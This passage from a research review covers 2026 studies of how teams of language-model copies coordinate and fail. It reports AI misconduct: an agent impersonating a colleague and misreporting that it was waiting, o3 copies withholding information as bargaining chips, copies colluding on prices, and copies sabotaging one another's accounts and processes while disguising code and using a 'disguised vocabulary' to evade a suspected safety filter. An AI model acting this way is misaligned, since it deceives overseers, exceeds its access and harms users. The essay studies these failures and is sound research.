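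Failing teams often have the information they need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs, nearly all by teams built with two of the frameworks that Cemri and colleagues had studied. The first error typically came about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the transcript contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The paper also gives an example from another collection, in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some files were. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

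The study left out successful runs, where an agent may have caught the error in time, so these percentages do not show how often checking fails in general. A single copy of Claude also labelled each transcript. But the results suggest that adding a copy to check the work is of little use if that copy reads the contrary evidence and carries on.

When copies of one model make the same mistakes, a job in which every part must succeed fails less often, but the copies are worse at checking one another. If ten copies always made their mistakes together, the ten-part job would fail 5% of the time, not 40%. Three agents who are each wrong 5% of the time and decide by majority vote would be wrong only 0.7% of the time if their errors were independent, but 5% of the time, the same as a single agent, if they always erred together. Real copies fall somewhere in between, and Kim and colleagues did not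 measure where.

### Breaking messages on purpose

Errors also arise when messages between agents get lost or damaged. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Messages Go Wrong* using fault injection, a standard engineering method in which researchers deliberately break something to see what happens. They made messages disappear or arrive late, damaged or incomplete in more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks. The teams worked as a chain, with each agent passing its work to the next, as a hierarchy, or as a flat group.

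Under these faults, the flat groups completed 53.0% of their tasks, the chains 3.3% and the hierarchies 3.2%. Nearly all of the difference came from faults in the message that passed an agent's results or evidence to the agent that would verify them or decide what to do. When that message never arrived, the flat groups' success rate was over 66 percentage points higher than the others'. When the fault hit an earlier message, such as a request for action or the result of a search, the three structures' success rates differed by less than one percentage point.

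The flat groups did better because the evidence could usually reach the deciding agent by another route. When a fault blocked every route, attempts to recover the evidence also failed. Switching to a flat group rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of the failed runs. Zhou and colleagues also tried keeping the structure and switching models, but this rescued only 0.2% to 4.5%, because even a more capable model cannot use a message it never received.

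About a fifth of the failures (20.7%) gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong, but the share rose to 76.2% when a message arrived with part of its content missing. An agent that receives nothing may wait or report an error, whereas a report missing two of its five findings can still look complete. The missing date format in the hotel example was the same sort of problem.

Huang and colleagues seem to contradict this result, since hierarchies were the most robust structure in their experiments. Faulty agents reduced performance by 5.5% in a hierarchy and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two structures. However, the faults in their study were different, because messages arrived but contained mistakes that an agent had introduced. Their hierarchy also had one agent above two others that talked to each other, so a second opinion was available. In both studies, a second source for the same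 information seems to protect a team, and a hierarchy may or may not provide one.

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, injected fifteen kinds of fault into three existing frameworks. MetaGPT, the imitation software company, works as a pipeline. In Table-Critic, a judge reviews each answer and sends bad ones back for correction. In Camel, two agents play the roles of user and assistant. The researchers took the tasks each team had completed without a fault and measured the share it could still complete with one injected.

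Faulty plans badly damaged the pipeline, MetaGPT, because every later stage built on them. When Jia and colleagues inserted steps that no agent could carry out, MetaGPT kept 43.8% of its successes with the model DeepSeek-V3 and 55.9% with GPT-5. Table-Critic kept more than 89% under planning faults. Repeated, looping and misdirected messages did the least harm. MetaGPT kept over 93% of its successes under these faults because ordinary code filtered out such messages before the agents saw them. This is compatible with the collapse of the chains in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, because there the team lost information it needed. Jia and colleagues tested each framework on a different kind of task (programming, questions about tables, and online shopping), so some of the contrast between the structures may come from the tasks.

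The researchers told the judge in Table-Critic to trust the other agent's answers without checking, then put mistakes into those answers. Oddly, the team did much worse with the stronger model, GPT-5. It kept only 6.3% of its successes because the judge followed the instruction. With DeepSeek-V3 it kept 70.6%, because the judge often ignored the instruction and objected. Reliable obedience would help a group of copies act on one plan, but it would also make a bad instruction from near the top much harder for the rest of the group to correct.

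### Sharing a budget and adding copies

In all their comparisons, Kim and colleagues test whether a given amount of computing power achieves more with one agent or with several. This is the right question for a company deciding how to spend its money, but Karnofsky's argument is about a growing population, in which every new copy brings its own computing power.

The difference matters most for PlanCraft, where teams had the largest loss in the study. They did badly because they had to divide a small budget and then use part of it to communicate. A population with computing power to spare could instead give one copy the crafting and a full budget while the other copies worked on something else. In finance, where the work divides well, the teams already did better than the single agent. The centralised teams needed about three times as many tokens per success as the single agent, but on work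 that splits easily, a large population could make up for this by using more copies.

More computing power does not remove the need to communicate. Across their small teams, Kim and colleagues found that the total number of turns grew roughly as (n + 0.5)^1.724, where n is the number of agents. At that rate, doubling the size of a large team would more than triple the turns. They project the curve only as far as ten agents, which would take 157 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. They tested teams of up to nine agents with two Google models. The weaker model did best with seven agents, and decentralised teams of the stronger one did best at a smaller size. The curve is a poor guide to thousands of copies, because they would hardly all talk to one another, and the number of turns would depend on how much they need to tell each other.

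The tasks were also very short. At Epoch AI's rate for human thought, 4,800 tokens is about ten minutes' work, and a job that short seldom needs a second worker. The experiments did not include any projects far too long for one agent to keep in its context. Copies would be most useful on those projects, which a single agent may not be able to finish.

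## Groups in which each agent knows only part of the answer

The teams that Kim and colleagues tested could fall behind a single agent for several reasons, since they had to divide the steps, spend resources on messages and pick up half-finished work. To study communication mostly in isolation, researchers take a problem that one agent can solve and divide the facts among several. If one copy succeeds with all the facts but a group holding the same facts between its members fails, the model has the skill to solve the problem, and the group failed because of what its members told each other or how they interpreted it.

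*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives a simple example in which one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. Both types are equally likely, so each agent can only say that there is a 50% chance that the order is right. They learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, but naming the two connectors settles the question. In a harder version with several product specifications, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60. Agents that exchange only their estimates can therefore fail even when every estimate is reasonable.

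### Two copies with half a puzzle each

In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of one model half a puzzle each, and neither half was enough to find the answer. The 32 kinds of puzzle included mazes, timetables and questions about family trees. The copies exchanged messages until one ended the conversation or they reached 50 exchanges. For comparison, a single copy received the whole puzzle and one chance to revise its answer. Answers scored between 0 and 1, and the "collaboration tax" is the single copy's average score minus the pair's.

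Across eleven models, the pairs scored an average of 28% lower than a single copy. The loss was 44% on mazes and other spatial puzzles, 24% on questions about relationships, and 15% on timetables and similar problems. The best models lost much less. GPT-5 lost 6% (0.994 alone, 0.932 in pairs) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 8% (0.945 alone, 0.869 in pairs), while the weakest models lost about half. On timetables and similar problems, Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each did better in pairs than alone.

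The puzzles were meant to be easy for a single agent, but GPT-4o mini scored only 0.575 when given the whole puzzle. For models like that, some of the pairs' loss might come from the difficulty of combining two partial maps. Sun and colleagues therefore gave one copy both halves, in the same partial form that the pairs had received. On the spatial puzzles, the average score was 0.748 with the whole puzzle, 0.699 with both halves in one context, and 0.426 with the halves in two contexts. The weights were the same in all three conditions, and most of the loss appeared only when different copies held the two halves.

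### Where the conversations went wrong

The researchers sorted the failures into four stages of a conversation. The first is grounding, which means that every claim comes from something one of the agents can see. In a street puzzle, one copy of Sonnet 4.5 announced a "combined map" before its partner had properly described the other half. It had swapped the rows and columns of its own half, so the walls were in the wrong places. The partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned where the walls were.

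The second stage is querying, or asking the partner for a specific fact. Two copies of GPT-4o mini, each given six clues to a logic puzzle, took turns announcing clues but never asked for one, and they got one of twelve details right. The third stage is integration, in which the agents combine both halves of the information before deciding. Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro skipped this stage in a maze, agreed to move one square to the right, and stopped there.

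In the last stage, re-derivation, the agent that receives an answer works through it again instead of just agreeing. In another maze, a DeepSeek copy drew a combined map with a wall in one square, called that square open a few lines later, and planned a route through it. It ended the conversation in the same message, so its partner had no chance to object.

A language model labelled the stages in every run, and its labels agreed moderately to substantially with those of four human experts. About two-thirds of the failed runs had problems at two or more stages, so it is hard to tell from the transcripts which stage caused the failure.

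Sun and colleagues got better evidence from an experiment in which they added four instructions to the prompt: cite the source of every claim, ask the partner a specific question early on, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and don't finish until the other agent has redone the work. The four together recovered 38% of the loss, with a 95% interval of about 24% to 52%. Without the instruction to redo the work, the other three recovered only 10%. Without the instruction to combine the facts, the other three still recovered 36%, although failure to combine facts had been the best single predictor of failure in the transcripts. The intervals are wide, but skipping that step may be more a sign of a bad conversation than its cause.

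The pairs in this experiment averaged only about 0.40 before the change, so they evidently consisted of weaker models. The same prompt might do less for GPT-5, which had little left to recover.

### A hidden profile in numbers

In those puzzles, each agent could see that it lacked some information. The agents were told in the instructions that their partner had a different view of the puzzle, and the mazes showed hidden squares as question marks. A hidden-profile task is harder because no information appears to be missing. The facts that everyone has favour the wrong option, and the facts that would correct this are each known to only one member.

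Suppose four copies must choose either Mill Road or Station Street as the site for a library, and every fact counts equally. All four know three facts in favour of Mill Road and one in favour of Station Street. Each also knows another fact in favour of Station Street that the others don't. Each copy therefore counts three to two for Mill Road, but the full count is five to three for Station Street.

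If the four copies vote immediately, Mill Road wins four to nil. If they first tell each other which site they prefer, each learns that the other three agree and has more reason to be confident in the wrong answer. When one copy reveals its private fact, the other three have three facts supporting each site, while the copy that spoke still prefers Mill Road. After two have revealed their facts, two copies prefer Station Street and two are tied. All four prefer Station Street, the right site, only after a third copy reveals its fact.

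A copy explaining its preference for Mill Road will naturally mention the three facts that support it, which the other copies already know. It also has a reason to leave out its one useful fact, which counts against its own recommendation.

The social psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus devised tasks of this kind in 1985 to study people. *Consilience* (2026), a paper on communication between agents, summarises a 2012 meta-analysis which found that human groups spend much more time on facts everyone knows than on facts held by one member. Groups whose members each have only some of the facts are also much less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members have them all.

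### How groups of agents did

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments with groups of Claude copies, including a hidden-profile test. Groups of four discussed two options in scenarios such as hiring, investment and buying property, then voted. A group succeeded if most of its members voted for the better option. Each model took part in 400 episodes.

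Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models succeeded between 17% and 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing, although a single agent with all the facts was right in nearly every case. The shared facts had led the members towards the same wrong answer, and discussion did not change their minds often enough. With 400 episodes per model, the gap between Mythos 5 and the rest is far too large to be due to chance, but this does not establish whether greater intelligence caused it.

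In an earlier study, *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 hidden-profile tasks and tested 15 models on them. Groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts. On 18 of the tasks, the researchers then made every agent disclose everything it knew in the first round. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for groups of GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which shows that the agents could use the facts well once they had them.

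Requiring agents to share information worked better than asking them to. On three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information might differ raised their score from about 23% to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. A fixed procedure required each agent, for two rounds, to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summed up the evidence and voted. This procedure raised GPT-4.1's score on the 18 tasks from 3.7% to 80.0%, even though nobody told the agents that their facts differed.

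Li and colleagues also ran three of the tasks with people, so their study is one of the few direct tests of whether copies coordinate better than humans. People with all the facts chose correctly 60.4% of the time, and groups with divided facts did so 38.5% of the time after discussion. GPT-4.1 copies did better than people when they had all the facts (73.3%) but worse when they had to learn them from each other (23.3%). This counts against the claim for GPT-4.1, but it is one model from early 2025 on three tasks, and Mythos 5 might well have beaten the same people.

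### Agents that give way to the majority

A member who has the right answer can also lose the argument. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, describe this with a simple model. Let *c* be the chance that an agent who disagrees with the majority goes along with it in public, and *a* the chance that it then adopts the majority's answer in private too. Let γ be the net rate at which open disagreement turns wrong answers into right ones. When nearly everyone is wrong, the number of agents who are right changes each round by a factor of

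1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)γ.

The correct minority grows only if this number is more than one, so *c*, which is how often dissenters give way, must be below γ / (γ + *a*). If *c* is higher, the right answer dies out. With *a* = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, for example, the limit is about 0.55.

The researchers estimated these rates for nine models in a hiring task much like the library example. Discussion helped less the further a group was above its limit, and it helped more when the researchers told agents to state their honest answer even if no other agent agreed. But their measure of "giving way" also counts agents that had changed their minds. When they made four of the models always state their private answer, only GPT-4o mini improved, because the other three already gave the same answer in public as in private.

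The models that reason at length before answering had a different problem. They tended to share the notes that supported their own choice and withhold the ones that pointed to the right answer. The same thing happens in the library example, and an agent can do it without meaning to mislead the others. GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model, disclosed more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion.

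### The limits of telling everyone everything

Forced disclosure works in these tasks because each agent knows a handful of short facts, but the information in real work is less tidy. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built problems from contracts, company accounts, medical papers and software, and identified a minimal set of facts that together settled each answer. Across eight models, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when these facts were split among a team than when one agent had them all. It fell another 19.9 points when the team members had to find the facts in the source documents themselves.

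Some of the loss came from how the coordinator asked for information. On financial problems, the coordinator often asked a narrow question of a member who held nearly all the relevant facts, and the member answered only that question. Simply inviting the member to contribute instead removed the extra loss that came from one member holding so many of the facts. An orchestrator that doesn't know what its subagents have seen may easily ask for too little.

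Too much information can also be harmful. In a set of tax problems, some members were given documents that contained none of the deciding facts, but sent messages about them anyway. These groups succeeded 21.2% of the time. When Park and colleagues deleted those members' messages, kept the deciding facts available, and had the same model decide again, success rose to 68.9%. Thousands of copies could not solve the problem just by sending each other everything they had read, because they would still have to pick out what mattered.

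### Withholding information for no gain

In the examples so far, agents mostly failed to share because they did not see what the others needed. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that obstacle in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Ten agents running on the same model took turns for 20 rounds. There were 100 pieces of information, and a public directory showed who held each one. Every agent always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces. Agents could request and send as many pieces as they liked without penalty, and a sender kept its own copy of whatever it sent.

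All ten agents were told to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. Each agent earned revenue only from the tasks it completed, so helping another agent did not affect its own revenue. The best policy was to ask for every missing piece, send whatever others asked for, and submit each task once it was ready. Under this policy a task takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each at a time can finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A simple program that followed this policy averaged 204.

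OpenAI's o3 completed 34 tasks, or 17% of that. The weaker o3-mini completed 103, or 50%. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the software sent every necessary request and the agents had to decide whether to reply, so the requests could not explain a poor result. In the other, the software answered every request truthfully, so a poor result meant the agents had failed to ask for what they needed or to submit finished work.

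| Model | Normal | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

*All figures are shares of the best possible result.*

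Copies of o3 worked almost perfectly when they could count on a reply, but hardly at all when they had to provide one. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash replied readily but were poor at asking and submitting. The researchers call o3's problem a failure of cooperation and Flash's a failure of competence.

This comparison is better at separating failures in asking from failures in answering than at identifying the agents' motives. In the normal version, o3-mini answered about 95% of the requests it received, yet its result fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests. Unwillingness alone should not cause such a large drop. Perhaps o3-mini could not keep track of so many automatic requests.

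The private notes that o3 agents wrote before acting also show that they withheld information on purpose. About 39% of the notes explicitly mentioned withholding or bargaining, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One copy called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Another planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", which is unnecessary if senders keep the information they send. So o3 seems to have misunderstood the game at least some of the time.

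Two remedies worked, but they did not match the two kinds of failure as neatly as the researchers suggest. Paying $1,000 for each piece sent, a tenth of a task's value, nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the best possible result. Spelling out the best policy raised it by 83%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had trouble asking and submitting, gained more from the explicit policy (21%) than from the payment (10%). But GPT-5 mini, which like o3 had failed mainly by not replying, also gained more from the policy (99%) than from the payment (75%). That is less surprising given that the policy included an instruction to send information to anyone who asked.

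The ten copies of o3 had the same weights, the same written goal and a directory of who knew what, but this was not enough to make them share. Like Alice and Bob in the discussion of Karnofsky's post, they seem to have put their own tasks first. Identical weights may even have made things worse, because all ten copies were inclined to wait for others to go first, while a human team usually includes some people who don't wait. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro were just as alike, but nearly all of them sent what the others asked for.

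## Anthropic's experiments with groups of Claude copies

In the experiment with o3, the researchers fixed the agents' turns, tasks and sources of information. Anthropic gave its agents more freedom in the experiments it published on 13 August 2026, which also include the hidden-profile test that most groups of Claude copies failed. Every agent in a group was the same model, and in the larger experiments the agents usually had to divide the work themselves. These experiments are therefore the closest test so far of the claim that AI copies would act as one.

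The evidence has some weaknesses. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, points out that Anthropic published them as a blog post, with no paper, appendix or code. The agents were also all Claude models, so some of their habits may come from Anthropic's training and might not appear in copies of another company's model. The models belong to three lines, Sonnet, Opus and Mythos, of which Mythos is the most capable. Within each line, a higher number means a newer model.

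### Bug hunting with and without a forum

The simplest way to find software vulnerabilities (bugs that an attacker could exploit) with AI is to assign separate agents to separate pieces of code and collect their findings. Anthropic compared this method with a swarm, a large group of agents with a shared communication channel and no fixed chain of command. It gave 45 agents identical prompts, a shared forum, and a virtual machine each (a computer simulated in software). The agents had to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided whether each finding was valid and new.

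With Mythos Preview as the model, the swarm found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The swarm therefore found 9.9 vulnerabilities per million tokens, compared with 3.2 for the separate agents.

But Anthropic had told the separate agents to concentrate on each project's core directories, whereas the swarm could look anywhere, and roughly half of the swarm's finds came from outside the core. Excluding those, the swarm found about 133 vulnerabilities, or 4.9 per million tokens. Anthropic regards the two methods as comparable on this measure. That seems fair, because the separate agents made only 21 finds, so the gap between 4.9 and their 3.2 could be luck.

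The calculation slightly understates the swarm's efficiency because it counts all of the swarm's tokens but only half of its finds. If the swarm spent half its tokens outside the core, its rate inside the core was about three times that of the separate agents. But the separate agents might have done just as well outside the core if Anthropic had sent them there. The swarm could both talk and choose where to look, so the experiment cannot show how much talking helped. A third group that could choose where to look but not talk would have been useful. It might have done badly, because copies with the same prompt might well have started in the same places.

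Both searches found 12 of the same vulnerabilities. The overlap could have been at most 21, far fewer than 266, because the separate agents found only 21. The swarm had found 12 of those 21, or 57%. If the 21 were a fair sample of what Mythos Preview could find in the core directories, the swarm's 133 findings there were about 57% of the total, which would be about 133 / 0.57 = 233. The true total is probably higher, because both searches were more likely to find the easy vulnerabilities.

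The swarm also missed nine vulnerabilities that the separate agents found with a quarter of the tokens. The separate agents had to search the code that Anthropic assigned to them, even if it looked unpromising. Members of the swarm searched where they expected to find the most vulnerabilities, built their own tools, and came to specialise in particular kinds of vulnerability. Anthropic concludes that the two methods complement each other, though it expects specialised and coordinated groups to do better in the future.

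The 45 copies seem to have lost little to poor coordination, but bug hunting needs little coordination. A copy that misses a bug does not spoil another copy's work, and two copies that find the same bug waste only some tokens. The result supports the part of Karnofsky's argument about resources. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that a real cyberattack would benefit more from coordination than this comparison suggests. A group can take more actions before the defenders respond, and an agent that finds one kind of weakness can ask another to look for it elsewhere.

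### Building a game together

Anthropic next chose a project whose parts depend on one another. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent again had its own virtual machine and access to a forum, and the group kept its code in a shared repository.

Programmers who share a repository usually make changes in separate copies of the code and then open pull requests, which are proposals to merge those changes into the main version. If two programmers change the same lines in different ways, their changes conflict, and one of them has to reconcile the two versions before both can be merged. The share of pull requests that a group merges is therefore a rough measure of how well its members' work fits together.

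A group could score well on this measure if its members simply stayed out of one another's way, so Anthropic also measured code sharing. If an agent wrote a share *s* of a file, then others wrote 1 − *s* of it. The agent's score is the average of 1 − *s* over all its files, with each file weighted by *s*:

code sharing = Σ *s*(1 − *s*) / Σ *s*.

An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would score (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18. Without the weights it would score 0.5, so the weighting keeps a small edit to another agent's file from making an agent look like a close collaborator. An agent that worked only on its own files would score zero, and one that made only small contributions to other agents' files would score close to one.

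The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but coordinated very badly. Groups of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, or 11 to 12 per agent, but merged very few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. For both models, the share of pull requests they merged fell steeply as the groups grew from 10 agents to 80.

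Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but they did so by hardly working together. The typical agent wrote nearly all of every file it touched, so its changes had little to conflict with. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the experiment, combined a high share of merged requests with relatively high code sharing, though its code sharing was still low in absolute terms.

Keeping to one's own files can be a sensible way to work, and human teams often give each part of a program an owner. Communication also takes up a larger share of an agent's work than of a person's. People may spend weeks agreeing on a plan in meetings because carrying it out takes months, but Anthropic notes that passing on context takes an agent about as much work as acting on it. However, the separate parts may not fit together, which was a common problem in an earlier study where copies of Opus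 4.8 worked in parallel on shared code.

Anthropic tried three versions of the prompt. The first told the agents to form teams and work together. The second told them which teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. The third made one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. None of this made much difference. Similarly, Pitre and colleagues found that giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect in the debates they studied.

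This experiment is weak evidence against hierarchy in general. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that the chief executive had a title but no real powers. The chief executive could not cancel another agent's work or control its budget, and the agents had no single list of tasks they all had to follow. An orchestrator usually has at least some such control through the scaffold, because its subagents do not start until it gives them a task. The experiment is better evidence that a sentence in a prompt is not enough to make dozens of copies follow one plan.

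All the games were poor. They ran at speeds unsuited to human players, had baffling interfaces, and were very hard to learn. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste and thinks they still need a lot of human direction in this kind of work. Anthropic reports no comparison with games made by a single agent, which might have been equally bad, so the quality of the games reveals little about teamwork.

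Teams of copies do better when the goal is clearer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a test in which agents had to rebuild existing programs from only the finished program and its documentation. Hidden tests checked whether the new version behaved like the original. A team of five copies, one of them acting as lead, was 2.2 times as fast as a single agent at reaching an average of 60% of tests passed. The team would have been five times as fast if the work had divided perfectly and no time had been lost to coordination. Some of the shortfall must come from steps that have to happen in order, which would slow any team. The team also used more tokens than the single agent.

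A team of ten copies of Opus 5 answered 93.6% of the questions correctly on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. That was 3.1 percentage points more than the best single agent. No team did worse than that agent, so the teams met at least the minimum requirement for a seamless group on this task. Doubling the team from five copies to ten increased its speed only slightly, from 5.6 to 5.9 times that of a single agent with a 10-million-token budget.

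### When every copy has the same idea

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 copies all started at the same moment. Each had to choose a name for its branch, the separate line of changes on which a programmer works before opening a pull request. Eighteen of them chose exactly the same name, "mvp-game-loop". (MVP stands for "minimum viable product", the simplest version that works, and a game loop is the cycle in which a program reads the player's input and updates the game.)

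The choice was reasonable for any one agent, because a simple working version is a good place to start. But a shared repository can hold only one branch with a given name. When a second agent tries to upload different work under that name, it must combine its work with the first agent's, overwrite the first agent's work, or choose another name. The names also suggest that 18 agents had set out to write the same part of the game, a kind of duplicated work that the fourteen failure modes don't include.

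If 30 people each picked at random from a hundred equally good names, about four of the 435 pairs would clash. Because 18 agents chose the same name, at least 153 pairs clashed. People don't choose at random either, but their experience and tastes differ, so a group will spread out to some extent even if nobody assigns the work. Copies that start with the same prompt differ only by chance, and hardly at all if one answer seems clearly the best.

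The copies showed the same tendency in tasks that left them far more choice. Anthropic asked groups to write short fiction without suggesting a subject, and in several runs more than one agent called its first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic told a swarm to work together, with each agent creating something impressive, over half the agents chose to build either a ray tracer, which produces images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

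Identical choices can be worse than wasteful when agents compete for something scarce. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up background programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Suppose ten agents share a system that accepts one job a minute. If nine of them ask once a minute and the tenth asks 30 times a second, the tenth will get nearly all the places. If all ten ask 30 times a second, each again has a one in ten chance, but the system must handle 300 requests a second. A copy that assumed the others would reason as it did could have foreseen this. The problem isn't special to copies, since human ticket buyers do much the same thing when they keep refreshing a web page, but a group of people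 would probably include some who didn't think of doing so. The experiment's figures come from a single run, and without knowing how many jobs the system could have accepted, it is hard to say how much harm the flood of requests did.

These collisions are often easy to prevent. Computer networks have long dealt with a similar problem by making each machine wait a random time before trying again. The agents could add a random number to their branch names, or a scaffold could number the agents and give each a different job. *The Agents Called a Truce* recommends building limits on requests into the system, where agents cannot change them. Anthropic suggests a central forum for agreeing on rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' prompts and on how inclined the model is to collaborate. It also expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different contexts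 and not all be Claude.

Having the same idea can also help, as it might have with the date format in the hotel example. Copies of one model are likely to do well when they need to match one another and badly when they need to differ, as when they divide up work.

Copies of Claude coordinated easily in a pricing experiment. Between three and eight agents sold the same product, which cost them all the same, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In the economic theory behind this game, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut one another until the price is barely above cost. When the copies had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. But any seller can copy a public price, and Anthropic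 did not report a comparison with people or with a mixture of models, so it is unclear whether identical weights made collusion easier.

Copies that make the same choice can still do badly as a group. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Players that always make the same move can only all cooperate or all defect, so they should cooperate. Anthropic had copies of Claude play this game repeatedly and gave them a chance to communicate. The copies settled on the same strategy, but they all defected at the same time and earned much less overall.

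Anthropic's main worry about the copies' similarity is that if one makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too, so a problem that would otherwise have stayed small can affect a whole system at once. For the same reason, Anderson recommends that developers use a different model, ideally one from a different family, to monitor agents.

### Three copies with conflicting instructions

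The copies in these experiments mostly had the same instructions, but Anthropic also tested copies with different ones. It started three copies of one model, each on its own virtual machine, and gave them the same Python program, which ran on a fourth machine. One copy had to convert the program to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. No copy knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model and observed each episode for four hours.

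The copies kept undoing one another's work, and copies of every model soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. In response, copies disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly searched for the others' processes and shut them down. They also disguised hostile code as something harmless or as the work of another copy. For instance, a copy of Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript copy's defences would not target it.

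This is the clearest evidence so far against the claim that copies share goals. The three copies had the same weights, which made each of them determined to finish its task. But their instructions gave them different tasks, and each copy obstructed the others to complete its own. If Anthropic had swapped the instructions of the Rust copy and the Go copy, the two would presumably have swapped sides.

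The experiment does not show how copies would treat one another if they knew they were copies. One copy of Mythos Preview hesitated to lock the others out because that would be "potentially harmful to real colleagues", so it may have thought it was dealing with people. The initial misunderstanding also made the conflict worse, since a copy that sees its work vanish has little reason to guess that another copy is following a different assignment in good faith. But explaining this to the copies would not have been enough to remove the conflict, because their three assignments would still have been incompatible.

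Copies can also fight when their assignments are compatible. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a case from its own use of Mythos 5, in which some agents assigned to solve maths problems had accidentally started in the same working directory. They shared files, tools and a limit on how often they could use an online service. Many of these agents killed the others' processes and tried to protect their own. They gave processes misleading names, started decoys, and wrote scripts to kill duplicates.

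Some of the copies did not realise what was happening. They assumed that a safety filter was scanning their reasoning and shutting down their processes when it found certain keywords, so they began to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". Anthropic had found no other such case in its monitoring, so the behaviour appears to be very rare. This case may have inspired the later experiment, which Anthropic says it based on behaviour it had seen in real use.

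The experiment was more a stress test than a sample of ordinary use, so its results don't show how often copies would fight in practice. *The Agents Called a Truce* points out that the researchers created the conflict and gave the copies administrator rights, without which they could not have locked one another out. It adds that an orchestrator with real authority could have prevented the fight by choosing one language before work began.

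### Truces and tournaments

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. Some ended by force, when one copy took away the others' access. Others ended in passivity, when all but one copy gave up, or in a truce, when all the copies agreed to a solution. The rest were still unsettled after four hours.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, or about 118 of 120. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended. Hyrax, a software company, puts the share that ended by force at 61% for Sonnet 4.6 and 60% for Opus 4.6. The copies of Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

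Nobody had given the copies a channel for negotiating, so in many of the truces they apologised in files or in the notes attached to their code changes. They also removed their hostile programs, explained that they had conflicting instructions and asked for a human to step in. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had acted with integrity, but "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (a hidden background program).

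The 98% figure describes only how episodes ended. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 often locked the other copies out before resolving the conflict constructively, and it counts an episode as a truce if the copy that won by force later reversed what it had done. A copy that can defeat the others within minutes can do a lot of damage before it makes peace. Anthropic concludes that a model that is better at carrying out tasks is not necessarily better at coordinating, and may resort to force sooner.

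Identical weights may have contributed to both the fighting and the truces. If a model tends to retaliate, three copies of it will probably keep escalating. If it tends to apologise and explain, the first copy to do so is likely to find the others receptive. A truce required all the copies to do the same thing, whereas an episode ended in passivity only if some copies gave up while another carried on, which means they reacted differently to much the same situation. Anthropic did not test the effect of identical weights by mixing models in one episode.

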